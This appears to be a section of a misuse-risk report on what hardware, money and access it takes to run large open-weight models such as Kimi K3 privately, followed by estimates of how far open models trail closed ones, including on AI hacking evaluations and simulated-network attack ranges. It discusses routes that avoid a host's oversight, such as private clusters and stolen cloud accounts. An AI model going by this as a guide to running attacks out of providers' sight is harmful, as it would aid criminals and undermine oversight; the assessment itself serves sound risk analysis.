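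This reading speed is slow compared with that of datacenter GPUs. A prompt of 8,000 tokens would take 34 seconds, and one of 100,000 tokens would take at least seven minutes. Cheaper desktops are slower still. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes running a two-bit version of Kimi K2.5 on four linked desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. They took 90 seconds to read about 8,000 tokens and 239 seconds to read 16,000. The time more than doubled because attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows faster than the length of the text. AMD also found that raising the number of tokens processed together from 512 to 4,096 doubled the reading speed, from 50 to 101 tokens per second.

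One way to reduce the problem is to run each phase on a different machine. Nvidia's DGX Spark does about four times as much arithmetic per second as the M3 Ultra but has a third of its memory bandwidth. Willison describes an experiment by EXO, a maker of software for linking computers, in which a Spark processed the prompt and sent the KV cache over a network cable to a Mac, which generated the answer.

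Software can also shorten the wait by keeping a cache of what it has already computed. This helps when an AI agent works through a long task, because it sends the model nearly the same text at every step, with a little added at the end. Umans, a company that hosts the model, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that almost 90% of the prompt tokens in its test came from the cache. A follow-up question in a session of a million tokens took about two seconds. A home user with the same kind of software would wait for the model to process a long document once, not at every question.

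### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

A gaming GPU has up to 32 GB of fast memory, while the computer it is installed in can have a terabyte or more of ordinary RAM. Mixture-of-experts models split well between the two. The GPU holds the attention layers and everything else used for every token, and the experts stay in RAM.

When a token needs an expert that is not on the GPU, the software can either copy the expert to the GPU or have the computer's main processor, the CPU, do that part of the calculation where the weights already are. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes both options. Copying is limited by the link between CPU and GPU, which *DALI* (2026), a paper on running these models on local PCs, also treats as the bottleneck. The current version of that link, PCIe 5.0, carries about 64 GB per second, so copying all 26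 GB of K3's active experts for each token would limit the machine to about 2.5 tokens per second. Using the CPU avoids the copying, but the CPU then becomes the slow part. The Adaptive Expert Assignment paper therefore proposes copying only the experts that many tokens need at once and leaving the rest to the CPU.

The best evidence on this approach comes from Wang and colleagues, in a paper accepted at OSDI, a leading peer-reviewed computer systems conference. Their machine had two AMD server CPUs, 1.15 TB of RAM with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second, and two RTX 5090 gaming GPUs. Serving one user, it generated 21.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1 and 22.4 with Kimi K2, both at their original 8-bit precision. A 4-bit version of R1 reached 28 tokens per second. On two knowledge benchmarks, the models scored within about 1.2 points of their published results, so they ran at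 these speeds with essentially no loss of quality.

Wang and colleagues also found that in each layer the GPU spends about 350 microseconds on attention, and then the CPU spends about 450 microseconds on the experts. Each is idle while the other runs, so a layer takes about 0.8 milliseconds. R1 has 61 layers, so a token takes roughly 61 × 0.8 = 49 milliseconds, or about 20 tokens per second. Since the CPU spends most of its time reading weights, they expect speed on a cheaper computer to fall roughly in proportion to its memory bandwidth.

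For long prompts, the GPUs did all the computation. The software copies experts to the GPU while it is still working on earlier ones. Thousands of tokens share each copy, so the slow link matters much less than during decoding. One GPU processed up to 1,200 tokens per second and two processed 1,800, so a 32,000-token prompt took less than 30 seconds. The method has no advantage for prompts under about 4,000 tokens, because the copying takes longer than the arithmetic.

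More GPUs can also speed up decode if the software is written to use them. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) reports that fetching experts on demand gave 4 tokens per second with one GPU and 86 with eight. Speed rose more than eightfold, probably because eight GPUs can keep many more experts in their own memory and so need to fetch fewer. KTransformers, an established program for this kind of hardware, got no faster with additional GPUs because it fixes each expert's placement in advance.

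K3 is harder to run this way than K2. A hobbyist's server with 768 GB of RAM and two RTX 5090s ran a two-bit version of K3, processing input at 50 to 70 tokens per second and generating output at about 4, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. The server has 832 GB of memory including the GPUs, but Unsloth's version of K3 in a similar format takes up 861 GB. The server may therefore have been reading some of the weights from disk, which would also explain why the speed rose during the test.

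The proposal to run the full K3 on four gaming GPUs and 2 TB of RAM looks more practical than this result suggests. Four RTX 5090s have 128 GB of memory, enough for the roughly 114 GB of weights that K3 stores at 16 bits. At the 947 GB per second that Wang and colleagues' software read from RAM, reading the 26 GB of experts needed for each token takes 27 milliseconds. The GPUs would need another 15 to 60 milliseconds, depending on whether they could all work at once. With some allowance for overhead, these figures suggest a comfortably usable 10 to 20 tokens per second, though this speed is estimated rather than measured.

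### Streaming from disk

If even the RAM is too small, the experts can stay on the computer's solid-state drive, and the software reads the ones it needs for each token. Willison (2026) reported on hobbyists doing this in March. One ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. Unsloth estimates that a compressed version of K2 Thinking runs at 1 to 2 tokens per second on a computer with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of RAM, and more slowly with less RAM.

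A post on Hugging Face describes WASTE, a program that does the same for K3 and generated about 0.33 tokens per second on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The bandwidth formula also applies here, with the drive's bandwidth in place of the memory's. WASTE's copy of K3 averages about three bits per weight, so it needs to read roughly 18 GB of expert weights per token. At 0.33 tokens per second, that is 6 GB per second, about what a fast laptop drive can deliver. Better software can keep more of the frequently used experts in memory, but it cannot increase the drive's speed.

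So a laptop can run K3, in a sense. In a day it would write about 28,000 tokens, or 21,000 words.

### Linking several machines

People who link computers can split a model by layers or within each layer, and the choice matters a great deal for speed.

Splitting a model by layers is simple. The first machine holds the first layers, the second holds the next ones, and each token passes through the machines in turn. With one user, only one machine works at a time, so adding machines increases the total memory but not the effective bandwidth. AMD's four desktops used software that splits models this way, over ordinary Ethernet, and generated 8 to 9 tokens per second.

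Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, which all read their slices at once, so their memory bandwidth adds up. But the machines have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 186 times per token for K3, so the delay on each exchange matters more than how much data the cable can carry. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) describes a test of four Macs, lent by Apple, in which a new feature of Apple's operating system cut this delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. At 300 microseconds, the waiting would hold K3 below 18 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. At 50 microseconds, it would take up 9 milliseconds per token.

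Geerling got around 30 tokens per second from Kimi K2 Thinking with the feature switched on. Creative Strategies used the same mix of machines and measured 25 tokens per second with the feature and 5 without it. The four Macs drew less than 450 watts. Geerling also tried another model, which ran slower as he added machines when the software split it by layers, but faster when the software split it within layers.

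Such clusters have practical limits. Tensor parallelism requires the model's dimensions to divide evenly across the Macs, so according to MindStudio a cluster can use only one, two, four or eight of them. When Geerling did his test, there was no switch for these cables, so he had to connect every Mac directly to every other one. He was also using prerelease software, and some of his runs failed or crashed the machines.

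### Draft models

A draft model is a small model that proposes the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects. For one user, checking several tokens takes hardly longer than writing one, since most of the time is spent reading weights and waiting. Using a draft model speeds up generation without reducing output quality, whereas compressing the weights gains speed at some loss of quality.

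vLLM's developers sped up K3 with a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time for K3 to check. This raised the speed from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight GB300s and from 118 to 370 on 16. LMSYS used its own draft model to raise the speed from about 113 to 423 tokens per second. These are favourable cases, and vLLM's published test used predictable text. Openzeka's gain on short answers was smaller, from 101 to 188 tokens per second on eight B300s.

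The gain from speculative decoding depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, each pass yielded 4.7 accepted tokens for code and 2.6 for creative writing. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports the same pattern for a 310-billion-parameter model on two linked desktops. A 2.9 GB draft model raised its speed from 22 tokens per second to 28 for prose, 45 for code and 67 for JSON, a rigid data format. Someone writing malware would therefore gain more from a draft model than someone writing propaganda.

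The table compares the setups and gives the time each would take to write 10,000 tokens. K3 could plausibly write that many for one hard question, because it always reasons at length before it answers and users cannot switch this off.

| Setup | Model | Tokens per second, one user | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GB300s with a draft model | K3 as released | 331 | 30 seconds |
| Eight GB300s | K3 as released | 111 | 90 seconds |
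| Four B200s | K3, 1-bit | 36 | 5 minutes |
| Four linked Macs, 1.5 TB | K2 Thinking | 25–30 | 6–7 minutes |
| Server with 1.15 TB RAM, two gaming GPUs | K2, 8-bit | 22 | 7 minutes |
| Four linked Macs, 2 TB | K3, 817 GB version | 14.7 | 11 minutes |
| Four linked AMD desktops, 512 GB | K2.5, 2-bit | 8–9 | 18–20 minutes |
| Server with 768 GB RAM, two gaming GPUs | K3, 2-bit | 4 | 42 minutes |
| Laptop with 128 GB, streaming from disk | K2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 hours |
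| Laptop with 64 GB, streaming from disk | K3, about 3-bit | 0.33 | 8 hours |

Unsloth found that its compressed 861 GB version of K3 matched the full model's top prediction for the next token 90% of the time, and its smallest version did so 79% of the time.

### Batching, and why fleets exist

If reading the weights takes most of the time, it is more efficient to batch users, reading the weights once to generate a token for each of them. In a dense model, all users need the same weights, so a second user adds almost no reading. Each new user of a mixture-of-experts model requires reading some additional experts, until the batch is using nearly all of them.

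If 64 users' tokens were each routed to 16 random experts out of the 896 in a K3 layer, together they would use 1 − (1 − 16/896)⁶⁴ ≈ 68% of the layer's experts. The server would read about 1.1 TB per step, compared with 136 GB for a single token, so it would read about eight times as many bytes for 64 times as many tokens.

Openzeka's test shows the effect on a real server with eight B300s. One user got 101 tokens per second. With 64 users at once, each got 27, and the server's total output rose about 17-fold to 1,759 tokens per second. The prompts were only 128 tokens long, so a real service would do less well, but serving many users at once would still raise the total. Draft models can reduce the total in a large batch, because checking rejected proposals takes time away from other users. Openzeka found that the benefit of a draft model disappeared at about 16 users, and at 64 it cut the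 total to 717 tokens per second. Draft models are therefore most useful to someone who has the machine to themselves.

Operators can process more tokens in total by serving each user more slowly. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, one GPU processes 7,855 tokens per second when each user gets 30 per second, and 2,027 when each gets 200. These totals appear to include prompt tokens, which take less computation than generated ones, so they are not comparable with Openzeka's.

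The memory left over for KV caches also limits how many sessions a machine can run at once. Umans found that a small K3 deployment could hold only two long agent sessions. With four or eight, the cache memory filled up and the sessions stopped making progress. LMSYS reached the same limit at 16 sessions on eight GB300s. SGLang's developers raised that limit to 48 by dividing the cache among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy.

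Small machines gain much less from batching because they serve too few people for many of the requests to use the same experts. When Wang and colleagues ran six requests at once on their server, total output rose by only 61%.

A company that wants to serve a million people at once, at the 27 tokens per second that Openzeka measured, needs about 15,600 servers with 125,000 GPUs in total. Each conversation runs on one server, so a person who wants only one conversation needs only one server, but has to pay for all of it while using about a seventeenth of its capacity.

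## What the hardware costs and who can get it

Someone who wants a single conversation with K3 can buy access to a shared server from a hosting company for a few dollars. The other lawful routes are renting a whole server, linking several desktop computers, and buying a server, which costs about as much as a house. For one user, most of the extra money buys privacy rather than a better model.

### Paying a host

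Any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, subject to its licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model in October and named seven platforms that offered it the same day. A customer needs an account, a way to pay and about as much skill as it takes to use a chatbot. Abacus AI includes Kimi K3 among more than 100 models in a plan that starts at about $10 a month, according to MindStudio's *Kimi K3 on 4 Mac Studios vs Abacus AI Supercomputer*.

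Hosts can charge so little because they keep their servers busy. *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*, a price page from the rental company DataPacket, lists a whole server from $40,228 a month. At the 1,759 tokens per second that Openzeka measured with 64 users, such a server would generate about 4.6 billion tokens a month, for $8.70 per million. A lone user, at 101 tokens per second, would pay about $150 per million even if they ran the server nonstop.

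The host can read every prompt and answer, and it can close an account. This gives it the kind of control that the developer of a closed model has, but customers choose their host, and if one host bans them, they can try another.

### Renting a server

DataPacket's monthly price comes to about $55 an hour for a machine that holds all of K3. Older chips cost less. Nathan Lambert guessed in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, that about 100 H100s would cost $10,000 a day, or about $800 a day for a server with eight. An H200 is much the same chip with more memory, so a server with eight H200s probably rents for somewhat more. That server is enough for Ergo or Kimi K2.6 in four bits.

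Running the model requires modest skill. Moonshot AI's download page gives two commands for running K3 with vLLM, one to install the program and one to start it. In practice, a model of this size needs some extra settings, which vLLM's developers also publish. At full speed, copying the 1.56 TB of weights to the server takes eight minutes over a 25-gigabit connection and 3.5 hours over a one-gigabit connection.

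Finding an available server may take longer. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". SemiAnalysis was helping AI labs look for capacity. Someone who wants a single server needs much less, but it comes from the same pool of chips.

The rental company knows who is paying and can see how much data goes in and out. It does not normally see the prompts, because the customer controls the software.

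### Buying Macs during a memory shortage

Among new machines, Apple's Mac Studio is a cheap way to get enough memory for the largest models, since its GPU can use nearly all of it. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, so four would have cost about $38,000. The cluster that Creative Strategies tested that December was worth $39,596, although two of its Macs had only 256 GB. The cluster's 1,536 GB of memory is slightly too little for K3 as released.

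Memory costs then rose roughly 350% in a year, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by TechRadar. Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version in March 2026, as MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reported. By May it had also withdrawn the 256 GB version, and buyers of the remaining 96 GB machine had to wait 9 to 10 weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026). When K3's weights came out in July, nobody could order a new set of Macs from Apple to run them.

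Alex Ziskind ran a compressed K3 on a cluster of four Macs that cost about $16,000 each, according to MindStudio. At that price, the four would cost about $64,000, but MindStudio's article describes the total as "well into six figures".

The 512 GB Mac Studio returned on 28 October with a newer chip, at $22,299. Four machines cost $89,196, well over twice the 2025 price. The memory upgrade accounts for $11,500 of the $12,800 increase on each machine. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) reported delivery times of about a month.

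A buyer who accepts a compressed model can pay about half as much. By TechRadar's figures, a Mac with 256 GB costs $10,799 and four cost $43,196. Apple charges less per gigabyte for the first 256 GB than for the rest. Four such Macs can run a four-bit version of Muse Spark Open, which takes up about 493 GB and needs more than one 512 GB machine when the software's working memory is included. Apple ran the model on four Mac Studios at over 36 tokens per second in a test it published as *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). Four 256 GB Macs should also hold the 817 GB version of K3 that Ziskind used, with about 200 GB left for the cache and the operating systems.

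MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that a single 512 GB Mac from 2025 ran GLM-5.2 at up to 17 tokens per second and K3 at up to 3. The Mac must have either run a drastically reduced version of K3 or read the model from disk.

Apple and its resellers have a record of the sale, but only the owner sees what the machines do. The cluster that Creative Strategies tested drew less power than many gaming PCs, so it would not stand out on an electricity bill. Some people may not need to buy anything. Creative Strategies notes that design studios and engineering teams often already have several Mac Studios, and suggests linking them. An employee could do this without their employer's knowledge.

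### Other desktops and second-hand servers

Nvidia's desktops cost more per gigabyte of memory than Apple's. The 64 GB DGX Spark starts at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*), or $78 per gigabyte, against $44 for the largest Mac. Some high-end desktops have 748 GB of memory and use Nvidia's GB300, the datacenter chip on which vLLM's developers tested K3. Supermicro's went on sale in September for about $91,100 (TechRadar, *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop*), and by November HP was asking at least $132,000 for its own (Leong, 2026, *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*). Either could hold Ergo or K2.6 in four bits, but not K3 as released, which four large Macs can hold for slightly less than the price of Supermicro's desktop.

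Putting gaming GPUs into a server with a lot of ordinary memory used to be the budget option, but the shortage has raised its price too. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, one user said 32 GB of new server memory costs about $1,000 or more, and another had seen second-hand 128 GB modules for about $2,000. At those prices, the 2 TB needed to run the full K3 this way would cost $32,000 to $64,000, not including the GPUs and the rest of the server.

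That discussion began with a plan to run K3 on a used server for $6,230 to $9,150. The author had not built the server and assumed that 64 GB modules of an older type of memory would cost $170 to $250 each, but another user said 128 GB of the same type cost about $1,800. The plan also allowed only 1.4 TB for the model's weights, which take up 1.56 TB.

A reply described a working second-hand server that its owner had put together for about $2,200. It ran a two-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a far smaller model than K3, at about 15 tokens per second. Two older gaming GPUs raised the speed to over 30. The setup took much more skill than linking Macs, because the owner had rewritten large parts of the software after asking K3 to review the code.

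### Buying a server

The shortage seems to have affected datacenter servers much less. In October 2025, Exxact, an American server builder, quoted $413,237 for a server with eight B300s and 2 TB of ordinary memory. By June 2026, its servers with the same GPUs started at $456,236, about 10% more. The real increase is probably larger, since the later price is for the most basic configuration, but it would have to be far larger to match the Mac's 135% rise. The shortage raised prices most for private owners because memory accounts for most of the price of a 512 GB Mac, while GPUs account for most of the price of a server.

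Prices vary widely between sellers. Ace Computers' *Powerworks Matrix B300 Server* starts at $727,569 with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. Not counting electricity, buying costs less than renting from DataPacket after 11 months at Exxact's price and 18 months at Ace's. The machine Exxact quoted in 2025 draws 15.5 kilowatts and comes with twelve power cables, so the owner needs either space in a datacenter or major electrical work.

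A private buyer would also attract attention. Supermicro reviews and verifies orders for its B300 server before shipping, reserves the right to cancel any of them, and quotes a lead time of two to three weeks after verification. It also requires on-site service, so it learns where the machine is, but it does not see the prompts once the server is running.

### Using someone else's account or machine

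A criminal can also break into a company's cloud account and rent GPUs at the company's expense, or use a stolen API key to buy tokens from a service that already runs the model. The provider can see as much as it would with an ordinary customer, but its records name the victim instead of the criminal. Renting a server with eight B300s adds more than $1,300 a day to the victim's bill, which someone will probably notice soon, while a few dollars' worth of tokens could easily go unnoticed.

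Hijacking physical servers is less useful for running large models, because an ordinary server has far too little memory and the owner of a suitable one is likely to be monitoring it. This kind of misuse is hard to count because victims may see the cost without learning what the thief ran.

| Route | Cost | Skill | Delay | Who else can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | From about $10 | Using a chatbot | Minutes | The host sees every prompt and answer |
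| Rented server, eight B300s | $40,228 a month | Basic server administration | Hours, if a server is free | The rental company sees the customer and the traffic |
| Four Macs | $43,196 to $89,196 | Linking computers, following published guides | About a month | The seller sees the purchase |
| Own server, eight B300s | $456,236 or more | Server administration, power and cooling | Weeks | The seller sees the buyer and the location |
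| Stolen account | Paid by the victim | Breaking in, or buying stolen logins | Varies | The provider, and the victim once the bill arrives |

### Who can run what

The next table shows what each of these actors could run on hardware it owns or rents. It leaves out hosted models, which all of them can use. Speeds are in tokens per second for one user.

| Actor | Hardware | Model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
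| Person with a gaming PC | One 24 GB GPU, 256 GB of RAM | K2 Thinking, compressed | 1–2 |
| | Used server, about $2,200 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2-bit | 15 |
| Person with $50,000 to $100,000 | Four Macs, 256 GB each | Muse Spark Open, 4-bit | 36 |
| | The same | K3, 817 GB version | About 15 |
| | Four Macs, 512 GB each | K3 as released | At most 35 |
| Small firm or criminal group | One rented server with eight B300s | K3 as released | 100–190 |
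| University or mid-sized company | Several servers of this kind | K3 as released, for hundreds of users | 100–190 when lightly loaded |
| State | A datacenter fleet | Any model it can download, steal or train, in thousands of copies | Little faster per conversation |

Ziskind measured the 15 tokens per second for the compressed K3 on the older Macs, so the new ones should be somewhat faster. The 35 tokens per second for the full model is the upper limit set by the new chip's memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second. K3.1 Pro should run at about the same speed as K3 on each of these machines.

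The biggest jump is between the first two actors. A person with a gaming PC can run a near-frontier model privately only very slowly or in a badly degraded form. With about $43,000, the same person could run one faster than most people read. This is a lot for an individual, but many small businesses spend as much on a van.

Renting lets people use hardware from a higher tier than they could afford to buy. Someone with $50,000 could rent a server like DataPacket's for a month and get several times the speed of the Macs. Where a company rents by the hour, even the owner of a gaming PC could afford to run the full K3 for an evening, since five hours at DataPacket's rate would cost about $275. But people at the bottom of the table couldn't afford to do this for long, and the rental company would know who they are.

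A person's budget is also a poor guide to the hardware they can use if they belong to a large organisation. For example, a researcher with an account on a supercomputer like Discoverer may be able to use far better hardware than he could buy. However, the operator keeps the logs and might notice what he was doing.

### Lambert's objection

Lambert wrote his post in response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. Some people argued that an open-weight model of the same ability would let large numbers of attackers exploit software that nobody had yet patched. Lambert replied that, besides the weights, an attacker needs a harness (the software that gives the model tools and lets it act) and enough computing power to run it all.

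Lambert put the leading closed models of the time at 3 to 5 trillion parameters and guessed that Mythos was about twice as large. He estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 H100s, at $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. He warned readers not to treat his numbers as ground truth. Many more people can download a model than can pay to run it at that price, though Lambert conceded that there were "still many" who could. He concluded that such a model would make the best attackers more powerful without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

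He was right that no ordinary individual could run a model of that size at a useful speed, but his price looks too high. A hundred H100s have 8 TB of memory, which is what 8 trillion parameters need at eight bits each. At K3's average of 4.49 bits, the weights would need only about 4.5 TB, and three servers with eight B300s each could hold them for about $4,000 a day. A criminal group with a good income could afford that, at least for a few weeks.

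The argument is weaker for models released since then. K3 has about a third as many parameters as Lambert's hypothetical model, and fits on a single server or four Macs. If an open-weight model of that size ever has the abilities that worried people about Mythos, the hardware to run it will cost about $89,000 to buy or $40,000 to rent for a month.

Lambert also assumed that attackers would have to run the model themselves. He wrote that people cannot use a leading system through "self-service cloud portals", but hosts offered Muse Spark Open to paying customers on the day of its release. An attacker who is willing to let a host see the prompts needs no hardware. Computing power is therefore a barrier mainly for people who want both a large model and privacy. They may well be the attackers an assessor should worry about most, but other people could misuse the model too.

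General-purpose harnesses are easy to get. On Ziskind's cluster, K3 built a working web app in about four hours using Open Code, a program that lets a model write and run code. Meta reports using its own tool, Muse Code, to fix bugs and add features to an iPhone app with a model running entirely on Macs. Lambert's point is stronger for specialised work. Nobody outside Anthropic knew what tools Mythos was using, and an attacker with a general coding harness might get much less out of the same weights.

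His objection is strongest for attacks that need many copies of a model at once. A hundred servers at DataPacket's price would cost $4 million a month, and anyone trying to rent them would compete with AI companies for the same chips.

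## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

What people can do with the machines described so far depends on how good the open-weight models are. Evaluators usually express this as a capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates published in 2026 range from two to ten months.

### Working out a lag

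In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models using the Progress Index, which scores many models on one scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over time because its tests change from version to version. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score and the day the open model's weights became public.

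Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The lag is 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, but 4 November is the right date for anyone who wants to run it privately.

The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best closed score to 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, 175 days before Amazon released Ergo's weights.

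The comparison also depends on the index. Willison noted at the launch that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's other index, K3.1 Pro had drawn level with Fable 5.1.

### What evaluators have found

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. Epoch AI treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

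That rule is generous. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on the definition. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

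Lags in hacking ability matter more to a misuse assessment than lags in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open-weight and closed models in October, using a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. The lag was therefore about seven months counting from GPT-5.4, the last closed model GLM-5.3 had beaten, or about six counting from GPT-5.5, the first it had not. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

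*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models on two kinds of hacking test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap at 4.3 months.

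The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The range that AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

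AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to sustain a long plan. It put the lag at four to seven months based on both kinds of test. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

AISI has since reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 dates from June and the weights of K3.1 Pro from November, so the lag was about five months.

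The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models on mathematics, science and software engineering as well as hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind the best closed models overall and four months behind in hacking. In a separate evaluation published in May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

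The longest estimate comes from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the comparison measured the time between a closed model first crossing a certain score and an open-weight model crossing it. Open-weight models took four to six months to catch up on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not published.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
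|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2026 | Attacks on three simulated networks | K3.1 Pro: about 5 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, first closed model to match the score | K3.1 Pro: 3; Ergo: 6 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3: 6–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Tests in several fields | GLM-5.2: 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro: 4–7 |
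| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average over five months | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Tests in several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about 8 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Time taken to cross the same score | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences come only from the end dates used. AISI measures the lag up to the open-weight model's release, while Barry's six to seven months run to October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so its lag by AISI's method would be roughly four to five months, about the same as GLM-5.2's.

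The choice of tests probably makes a larger difference. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or similar ones, and keep adjusting it until its score rises. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. If so, estimates of the lag based on public tests are too short.

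Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models depend on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government tests of its hacking ability fit AISI's earlier range of four to seven months behind, while Raschka's general index put K3 only 95 days behind at its release.

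Private tests can err in the opposite direction, making the lag look longer than it is. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret may avoid the developer's service and run the model through another host. If that host has set the model up badly, the model will score lower.

A model can also be further behind in one field than in another. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by less in hacking than it did overall, while K3 seems to have trailed by more. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If that is true, K3 may have learned less about hacking because Anthropic's models refuse many such requests, though this is speculation. In a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

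The gap may be larger on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, each with a workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The sample is small, but a long criminal project probably resembles this work more than it resembles a set of short questions.

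Token limits can hold back models that think at length. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens per task and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. AISI does not report a similar check for the ranges, so the limit may have stopped some models from getting further there. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with a single target has good reason to make that effort.

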